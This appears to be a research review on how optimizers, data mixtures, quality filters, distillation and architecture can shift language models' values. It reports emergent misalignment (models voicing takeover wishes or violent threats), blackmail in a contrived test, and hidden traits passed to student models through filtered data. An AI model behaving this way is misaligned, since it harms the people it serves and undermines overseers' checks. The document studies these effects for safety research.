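In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks on real financial data to predict how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), ran each of the 12 combinations 13 times, and tested the models on 564,795 observations. For 59 of the 66 possible pairs of combinations, the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

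The models nevertheless made different predictions. To rule out chance, the researchers trained networks with different optimizers from the same starting weights and on the same data in the same order. They compared the gap in predictions between optimizers with the gap between repeated runs of a single optimizer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer altered predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning the training with the same one. The models' predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecasting error, even though the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of that amount.

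The differences also affected decisions. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to choose portfolios, some portfolios required much more trading than others for a similar return relative to risk.

The only exception among the 12 comparisons was the transformer with Adam and Muon, where changing the optimizer made no more difference than running the training again. This architecture and this switch matter most for language models, but the result is only mildly reassuring because it comes from one noisy forecasting task and three sets of starting weights. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence from Liu and others, in which versions of GPT-2, an early language model, memorized more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

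Optimizers may also differ in how much of a model's earlier training survives later stages. In a demonstration by Pascanu and colleagues, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits one pair at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. After training with Shampoo, a relative of Muon, it still recognized some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

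Language models also learn in stages, so a developer who instils a value in one stage needs it to survive the next. Pascanu and colleagues present their demonstrations as closer to thought experiments, and want researchers to deliberately design optimizers that produce desirable properties. If that is possible, a developer who chooses an optimizer only for speed may also be affecting those properties without knowing it.

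### Emergent misalignment

The most relevant evidence on language models comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. Jan Betley and others discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

In a typical example, Schreiber and Goldstein asked versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. A version fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

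Training examples of insecure code underspecify how a model will behave on other tasks. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless would fit the examples, and so would a model that is harmful in general. If training settings can affect which of these a developer gets, some settings should produce a model that fits the examples equally well but behaves better on other tasks.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, which control how the step size changes during training. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

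At first, some runs seemed to behave better than others with the same or higher training loss. The largest such gap was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale on the 24 questions commonly used in this research, but it fell to about 4 points on 200 everyday questions and about 2 on 320 questions designed to reveal harmfulness. The largest gap among many pairs of runs always partly reflects chance, and chance has a greater effect when there are few questions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had found no meaningfully better solution at the same loss or lower. Training loss predicted behaviour well on the 320 questions, where runs that fitted the bad advice more closely tended to behave worse.

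This is the best evidence here that a routine training setting does not affect a model's values, but it is limited. The team used only one model and one dataset in this experiment, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They varied the schedule, not the optimizer. Many of the schedules produced very similar loss curves, so they may not have changed training enough to produce a different outcome.

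The amount of training had a clearer effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and compared each one with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no significant sign of misalignment. Its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last copy without significant misalignment had on average 93% of the skill. These copies may still have been affected, because a test can miss a small difference.

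The learning rate also mattered. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers access to intermediate copies of the model, so Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o with 3% of the default learning rate instead. This removed about 77% of the misalignment and preserved about 98% of the skill.

Stopping early did not work for every dataset. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after acquiring only 39% of the skill, and none could reach 90% without misalignment. Giving patients dangerous advice is already a form of the harm that the test measures, so a model could not learn much of the task before failing the test.

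The two studies seem to disagree about whether misalignment rises as training progresses. Zhang and colleagues found that it rose as the loss fell, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that it was almost unrelated to how well a model had learned to write insecure code. One possible explanation is that the loss keeps falling after the skill has levelled off, since a model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can still assign such code a higher probability.

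If so, a new optimizer could change a model's values without favouring a different kind of solution. A developer who replaces Adam with a faster optimizer and keeps the same number of steps will usually end at a lower loss. When the fine-tuning data includes harmful examples, the lower loss could mean more misalignment. Stopping training sooner might avoid the problem.

None of these studies trained the same language model with two optimizers and compared the resulting values. Such an experiment would need several seeds for each optimizer. It would also need to compare the models at the same loss, because otherwise a difference in values could arise simply because one optimizer had trained the model further.

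## How does the data mixture change values that nobody set out to train?

A new data mixture changes the text a model learns from, while a new optimizer changes how the model learns from the same text. Developers change the mixture often, because training on a token takes the same compute whether or not the model learns anything from it. Quality filters discard pages that look like spam or gibberish, deduplication discards repeats, and synthetic text replaces more expensive writing by people.

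Developers also adjust the proportions of what remains, often with small trial models like the Olmo team's. If $\theta(w)$ is the trial model trained with proportions $w$, and $S$ is its average loss on a set of benchmarks, the proportions for the full-size run are

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \, S(\theta(w))$$

If text from a programming forum lowers $S$, the developer will include more of it, along with whatever opinions the forum's users express. The developer will treat two mixtures with the same $S$ as equally good, even if they would produce models with opposite views on immigration.

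Adding a test of values to $S$ could fix this, but the trial models may be too small for the test to work. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models of several sizes on documents describing a particular motive. The documents changed the behaviour of models with 12 billion weights or more, but had no effect on a model with 4 billion at any of the three amounts of text they tried. The Olmo team's trial models had at most a billion weights.

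### Whose text a quality filter removes

Many quality filters are small classifiers trained to tell a "good" collection, such as Wikipedia and published books, from ordinary web pages. Developers then favour the pages that most resemble the good collection. Other filters apply fixed rules about length, repetition and symbols. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested filters of both types, along with some that detect English, on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page.

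DeepMind's fixed filtering rules for its Gopher model removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites, 42% from jewellery designers, 19% from legal sites and 16% from counsellors. Regions differed less, with 31% removed for eastern Asia and 26% for northern Europe. A corpus that started with equal numbers of fashion and legal pages would end up 60% legal (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.53)). Some of the classifiers also, in effect, filtered pages by topic.

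*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a quality filter on American high school newspapers, matched to local demographic data. The filter favoured writers from urban areas with better education, larger schools and more expensive homes. The researchers argue that filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment" about which text is good enough to train on.

These findings describe only the text. People in wealthy cities may well hold different views from people elsewhere, but the findings don't measure how much of that difference reaches a model.

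### WildChat and Alpaca

A model can pick up stances from the dataset used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model to follow instructions, the WildChat dataset made it more neutral on immigration, while the Alpaca dataset made it more supportive. They saw the same general pattern on other topics and in three other models, a larger Llama and two from the Qwen 3 family.

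To find out why, the team found the examples in each dataset that resembled their 550 test questions and judged each example's stance. Of these examples, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. The models had moved towards the most common stance in their training data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers and tended to avoid taking sides. They see Alpaca's supportive stance as typical of synthetic instruction data, which is often overly agreeable.

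Llama's neutral share had almost reached its peak after 9% of the training steps on WildChat. Stopping early would therefore do little to prevent the shift, although it prevented most of the misalignment in some of the insecure-code experiments.

The comparison covers only two datasets, which differ in many ways besides stance. Developers also tend to replace only part of a dataset, and replacing a tenth of the examples may not have a tenth of the effect.

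### Text about AI

Web text contains a lot of discussion of AI, much of it about systems that deceive or turn on people. A model trained on this text may learn to predict that an AI will behave badly, and then behave that way itself when told it is an AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material in a stage called *midtraining*. One model trained on the unaltered text. For another, the team used a keyword list to remove documents about AI, and the list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behave either badly or well. These documents cost about $500 per billion tokens to produce.

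The team then asked each model 4,174 questions with two answers each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, and the team held out the rest to see whether any effect would generalize. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included many safety examples.

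The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The last column covers the questions that were not held out, asked with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
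| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Post-training reduced most of the differences but did not eliminate them. Surprisingly, the model trained with added documents about bad behaviour throughout ended up better than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. When they added such documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, the model stayed worse than the baseline. The position of a document in training can therefore matter more than the number of similar documents. Developers often order training data to improve a model's skills, as the Olmo team did when it saved selected maths and code for the end.

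Of these changes, removing text is the most similar to an efficiency change. The keyword list was crude and also matched a news story about a public discussion of military AI ethics. A quality filter could accidentally remove a lot of writing about AI, and a developer might not notice. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by an average of one point across seven capability benchmarks, but their rates of misaligned answers differed by about six points.

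The team trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. The rise from 45% to 51%, for example, disappeared on the held-out questions. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the effect of adding documents about good behaviour, because it appeared in all six models that received them. However, those documents closely resembled the test, and fictional stories about virtuous AI systems worked much less well. The test also had models choose between two written answers, which is far easier than behaving well over a long task.

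### The last text before fine-tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested choices closer to the ones developers make every day. They took a partly trained Olmo model with a billion weights and made six copies. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens from a single source:

- ordinary web text
- web text from a different filter
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text
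- writing about how AI should behave
- safety text, with harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts

After identical SFT, the copies were within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and capability. The researchers then gave them all identical DPO on a popular dataset. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on safety text. A developer who compared the two only after SFT would have missed this difference in how they responded to further training.

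The other four sources gave little or no more protection than ordinary web text. This is mildly reassuring about efficiency changes, since it suggests a developer could switch web filters, or use maths or synthetic lessons instead, without much effect on how well refusals survive. The advantage of safety text also shrank to almost nothing when the final 500 million tokens equalled only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training data. But the experiment mainly measured refusals, and other values might respond to other kinds of text.

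### Which stage matters most in a production model

*SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test on much larger models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them SFT but no reinforcement learning. These models behaved very similarly to the released ones on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating in a coding task, and 50,000 real user prompts.

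For Gemini, then, a change to the pretraining or SFT data seems more likely to affect safety-related behaviour than a change to the later stages. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT, and the team warned against assuming that other model families work the same way. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's safety RL might be weak. If so, a developer with stronger RL could get a different result.

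Bhatia and colleagues found something similar in their small models. Preference optimization on two popular datasets mostly left stances where SFT had put them, because the chosen and rejected responses usually differed more in style than in stance. There were exceptions, such as SimPO raising support on climate change by 0.27. Response pairs written to take opposite stances could move a model much further.

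Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, found that removing bad examples from SFT data often works poorly as a way to protect a model's values. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 prompts. The resulting model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

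Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date barely changed the confusion about the year, and dropping the 540 role-play prompts barely changed the blackmail. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with another model's largely removed each behaviour. Filtering out a few percent of the examples may therefore leave a trait in place, while regenerating their answers with a cheaper model may change it.

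The team also replaced answers at random. Confusion about the year changed roughly in proportion to the share of Gemini answers, but fewer of them seemed to be enough to affect blackmail, so a developer can't reliably predict the effect of a partial swap from that of a full one.

### When later training erases the shift

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the good-behaviour documents, another on the same amount of the bad-behaviour documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

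The copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, although by less than in the original study. The good-behaviour and bad-behaviour copies scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent. Training for capability alone had apparently removed most of the effect outside the original questions.

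Baines and colleagues looked more closely at when later training overrides earlier training. They invented a game in which a model assigns one of five ships to a trade route, either by following a charter with seven rules or by choosing the cheapest ship. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these two motives. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

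Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. One model first trained on charter documents and another on profit documents. The fine-tuning examples were equally compatible with following the charter and seeking profit, so the earlier documents determined which motive each model learned. When the motives later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model took the cheapest ship 92% of the time.

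The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The first model now followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would probably have missed the change.

These results suggest that later training overrides earlier text unless its examples leave open which motive is right, in which case the earlier text determines the model's motive. OpenAI's result doesn't fully fit this pattern, because maths and coding problems have little direct bearing on whether an AI should deceive anyone. The training method may be part of the explanation. Baines and colleagues found that, in a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34% when followed by SFT, but by only 8% when followed by RL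 without written reasoning.

The 2% result also suggests that deduplicating fine-tuning data could alter a model's values. Suppose only 164 examples show whether the model should put a rule before profit, and someone wrote them all from one template. A tool that keeps one example from each group of near-duplicates would cut their share of the data from 2% to about 0.01%. The remaining data would fit either motive almost equally well, so the model's choice could depend on what it learned about rules and profit in pretraining.

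## What does a student model pick up from its teacher in distillation?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more expensive to run, and the student learns to do much of the same work for less. The student may also pick up tendencies the developer didn't intend to pass on, or fail to pick up the effects of safety training the developer was relying on.

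### Text or probabilities

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on answers written by the teacher, using the usual SFT loss, as with the Alpaca dataset. This requires only the teacher's text, so a developer can distil another company's model.

A developer who can also see the teacher's probabilities, $p$, can train the student to match them for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \sum_{v} p(v \mid s_t)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid s_t)}{q_\theta(v \mid s_t)}$$

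Here $s_t$ is the text before the $t$-th of $N$ tokens, and $q_\theta$ is the student's probabilities. The loss is zero only when the two models' probabilities are equal. The student learns more from each token this way than from the teacher's text alone, because if the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the text shows only the word that was sampled. Distillation is the standard way to make a cheap model because the teacher's expensive training is already done, and its answers cost far less than answers written by people.

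### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The experiment has four steps, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*:

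1. Give a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by instructing it to love owls, for example. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that refers to the trait or isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

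A second student, the control, trains in the same way on numbers from a model without the trait, so any change caused merely by training on numbers should appear in both students. Cloud and his co-authors found the effect for both animal preferences and misalignment, and with numbers, code and written reasoning as training data.

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original experiments mainly used, so van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment on open models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. The effect replicated in Qwen2.5-7B and was larger for politicians than for animals. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

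The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. Some Qwen students, including those for elephants, dogs and tigers, became less likely than the control to name the target animal. Training on the animal teachers' numbers also reduced Qwen's share of valid answers to the question from about 99% to about 50%.

The five training runs for each trait all used the same 10,000 examples, so they probably understate how much the result varies. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

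### Why a shared starting point matters

Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student start from the same weights. A short theorem helps explain why. Suppose both models start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through one small gradient step on some loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}$. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's probabilities on any text at all. To a first approximation, this step cannot raise the student's $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}$, and it lowers it if the teacher's step changed the probabilities on that text.

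The proof uses a calculation by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They made it for a vector added to a model's internal activity, but the same algebra works for weights. Let $\Delta_T$ be the teacher's small change in weights. The student's first step in training on the teacher's probabilities is approximately

$$\Delta_S = \eta F \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information, measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's probabilities on the training text. For any change $\Delta$, the number $\Delta^\top F \Delta$ is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. This gives

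$$\Delta_T^\top \Delta_S = \eta\, \Delta_T^\top F \Delta_T \ge 0$$

and the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's change was a gradient step of size $\varepsilon$, so $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}$. The student's loss on the trait therefore changes by about

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}^\top \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \Delta_T^\top F \Delta_T \le 0$$

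A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee. Training also moves it towards the teacher's outputs, but the gap between the two models includes all the differences they started with, and the trait may be a very small part of that gap.

The theorem doesn't imply that one step transfers much of the trait. Suppose two of the teacher's weights changed by 1 each. The first strongly affects which numbers the model writes ($F = 4$) and the second barely does ($F = 0.1$). With a learning rate of 0.2, the student recovers 80% of the first change after one step but only 2% of the second. After 100 steps, it has recovered nearly all of the first and 87% of the second. If the love of owls depends on the second weight, the student picks it up slowly.

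Chen and colleagues observed this order of recovery in Qwen. They also compared the two kinds of distillation on the same text and found that students trained on probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists of numbers, while students trained on the text alone fell well short even with tens of thousands. The teacher samples each token, so the text contains random noise, and long training amplifies this noise in the directions that the numbers barely affect. A developer who switches from text to probabilities to save data may therefore also give the student a much clearer copy of any hidden trait. However, the experiment trained only one vector, which is much simpler than training a whole model.

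### How the trait accumulates

Two studies trace the trait to a direction inside the model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. If adding an animal's vector directly to the model couldn't change its preferences, the preference for that animal generally didn't transfer through numbers either.

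In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, published in September 2026, Zhixuan Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined how individual training examples contribute. For a prompt $x$ and a response $r$, they define the *preference gap* as

$$G(x, r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait}, x) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}, x)$$

where the second term is an average over several neutral instructions. A list of numbers has a positive gap if the model is more likely to write it when told to love owls. A single list can have a negative gap, but the average over the teacher's own lists cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes what the teacher writes.

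A single example has a weak and irregular effect. The correlation between an example's gap and how far it moved the student in the trait's direction was between 0.05 and 0.27. The researchers also sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was between 0.77 and 0.85. Averages usually correlate more closely than individual examples do, so the increase is partly a statistical effect, but it fits the researchers' explanation that many small effects add up.

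Transfer between model families was much weaker. After training on Qwen's numbers, Qwen students named the owl 10.4% of the time. The rate was about 1% with Llama's numbers and 2% with Gemma's, close to the 1.1% for a Qwen model without this training.

The main dispute is over how much this depends on the fine-tuning method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested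 without one, compared with a starting rate of 8.9%.

Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA), and only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Under plain SGD, a few parameters with very large gradients masked the signal. It isn't clear that training all the weights always prevents the effect, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how its service fine-tuned the models that showed it most reliably. LoRA and Adam are both routine choices, and a developer who switches to LoRA to save memory could make a student more likely to pick up its teacher's hidden traits.

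### Opinions passed on through maths problems

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Yang Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested something closer to ordinary practice than passing on a love of owls through lists of random numbers. It used pairs of Llama 3.1 teachers trained on survey answers. In one pair, one teacher sided more with Democrats and the other with Republicans. Other pairs differed on questions that divide people by education or religion.

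The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can resolve ambiguous sentences, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. None of the training data for the students included opinion questions. After training on a single dataset, each student answered the survey questions. The researchers counted how often its answers matched each group's majority answer and calculated

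$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of matches with the two groups. The table shows the difference in agreement, in percentage points, between models from opposing teachers.

| Model | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 student (3 billion) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
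| Qwen 3 student (1.7 billion) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 student (1 billion) | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average difference was positive for every dataset, student model, demographic attribute and way of training the teachers. Each result averages over the other factors, so some combinations may have shown no transfer. The students acquired only about 2 to 9% of their teachers' difference on the covered questions. Retraining the opinion-trained models with new seeds typically changed their agreement by about 1 to 8 points, so the consistent direction across many pairs of students is better evidence than a gap of this size in a single pair, which could easily be chance.

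The students may have copied a habit of choosing certain option numbers, as well as or instead of an opinion. The survey questions had numbered options, and when Yang Liu and colleagues reversed their order, the opinion-trained models' apparent preferences usually reversed too. Some teachers also differed greatly in how often they chose option 1 on WinoGrande. But transfer also occurred with MMLU, which uses letters, and GSM8K, where the teacher writes out a solution. This makes it less likely that the students simply copied option numbers, though the survey itself still used numbered options.

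The result seems to conflict with the finding that transfer needs a shared starting point. None of the students started as a copy of its teacher, and the OLMo student changed more than the Llama student did. One explanation is that the theorem guarantees a push towards the trait when the models share a starting point, but doesn't rule one out when they don't. Blank and colleagues point out that a vector can affect a model's text both in ways specific to that model and in ways other models can learn from. Written maths solutions probably contain more of the effects other models can learn from than lists of random numbers do.

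The two experiments also differ in sensitivity. Comparing students of opposing teachers over many survey questions can detect a shift of a few points, while asking for a favourite animal may show nothing until owls become the most common answer. The evidence is consistent with strong transfer between copies of the same model and weak transfer between different models. But the students in the opinion experiment were all trained with LoRA, so it doesn't establish whether weak transfer would still occur with full fine-tuning.

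### Losing the safety training

A student can also become less safe while learning a harmless skill. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into three small models from the same families. The small models had already been through safety training. The training data was a popular set of ordinary instructions, and each student was trained in two formats. The chat format contains the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and the plain format leaves them out. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded, with all tests run in the chat format.

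| Student | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat format also improved the students' ordinary answers the most, so a developer who looked only at those answers would choose that format. When the researchers used the chat format for only the teacher or only the student, the HarmBench results for Llama and Gemma stayed within about 1.3 points of the original.

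The teacher wasn't the only cause. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, also raised the rate, to 31.9% for Qwen (slightly more than distillation did) and 22.5% for Llama (much less than distillation did).

The teacher's safety training may not carry over to the student. *DART* (2026), which used distillation to teach a model to recognize when it is justified to treat demographic groups differently, found that the student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's outputs safe. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found a safety gap between teacher and student even when the distilled reasoning was about safety.

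A student can fail to learn its teacher's refusals and still pick up a hidden trait, as in subliminal learning. Harmless questions rarely give the teacher a reason to refuse, so training on its answers doesn't settle how the student will respond to harmful requests. Those same answers can contain traces of a hidden trait if the trait changes how the teacher writes them. What the student learns depends on both the teacher's traits and the training text, so a developer can't assume that the useful traits will transfer and the unwanted ones won't.

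When developers design distillation for safety, students can pick up some of the teacher's behaviors without others. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students became safer without adopting this habit.

### Can filtering make distillation value-neutral?

Filtering can remove answers that openly express an unwanted value, but the number experiments show that a student can pick up a trait from data that contains no such answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number lists written by a teacher with the trait from lists written by a control teacher. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, even though the lists could change a student's preferences.

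A teacher's weakened safety behavior can pass to a student in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made Llama and Qwen teachers less likely to refuse harmful requests, then trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The students inherited part of the drop in refusals, sometimes more than half of it with Qwen. Filtering the training data for harmful content would probably not have removed those answers.

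A better filter could use the preference gap. When Zhixuan Liu and colleagues sorted Qwen's lists by their gap, students trained on the lowest groups acquired a much weaker owl preference. They also tested a penalty for moving too far in the trait's direction during training. It reduced the Qwen student's owl preference from 30.7% to 1.7%. With a malicious teacher, it reduced the Qwen student's rate of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. Accuracy on the number task barely changed in Qwen but fell by about four points in Llama's animal experiments. Both methods require the developer to specify the trait in advance, so neither protects against a trait that nobody has thought to look for.

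Using a teacher from another model family would probably reduce transfer further, but the opinion experiment suggests that it might not eliminate it.

Whether distillation is value-neutral also depends on what it replaces. If the teacher's answers replace answers written by people, distillation is value-neutral when the student ends up with the values it would have learned from those people. Filtering can help here by removing some of the teacher's influence. If the student replaces the teacher in use, distillation is value-neutral when the student keeps the teacher's values, including its refusals. Filtering cannot add examples of refusal missing from the data. In either case, the developer has to test the student itself, because clean training data are not enough to show that its values are unchanged.

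## What do new architectures and lower precision change?

A network's architecture is the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, not including the values of the weights. Most architectures can represent almost any function, given the right weights. But some functions appear across a wide range of weights, and training finds them more easily than functions that need very exact weights.

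Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured this preference without training anything. They gave small networks random weights, computed each network's output over a grid of inputs, and split the result into waves of different frequencies. If $a_k$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$, one of their measures of complexity is the average frequency:

$$C = \frac{\sum_k k\, a_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

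A smooth function with 90% of its strength at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9. Swapping the two shares gives a jagged function with a complexity of 9.1.

How complex the random networks' functions were depended heavily on the *activation function*, the nonlinear step between layers. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, nearly all the networks computed simple functions. With a sine wave, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Layer normalization and residual connections, both standard in language models, pushed networks towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, pushed them towards complex ones. Changing the activation function also changed how repetitive an untrained GPT-2's text was. Gradient descent can't be the only source of simplicity bias, because none of these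 networks had been trained.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activation function affects which of two cues a network uses. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. The researchers then optimized one activation function to favour the photograph and another to favour the digit, and each shifted the network's reliance in the intended direction. With enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the digit, the simpler cue. A change made only to save compute, without this optimization, might have a much smaller effect.

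Architecture also seems to have a smaller effect on language than on toy tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the main nonlinear steps in small transformers with curves fitted to each task. On some toy arithmetic tasks, the new models learned two to three times faster and varied less between seeds. On English text and computer code, the improvements were consistent but small. The experiments measured how well models learned each task, so they don't show whether two architectures that predict text equally well would behave alike when the cues they rely on conflict.

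### Mixture-of-experts and cheaper attention

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied where refusal arises in three open mixture-of-experts models and found that it was spread unevenly across their components. They didn't compare these models with ordinary ones trained on the same data.

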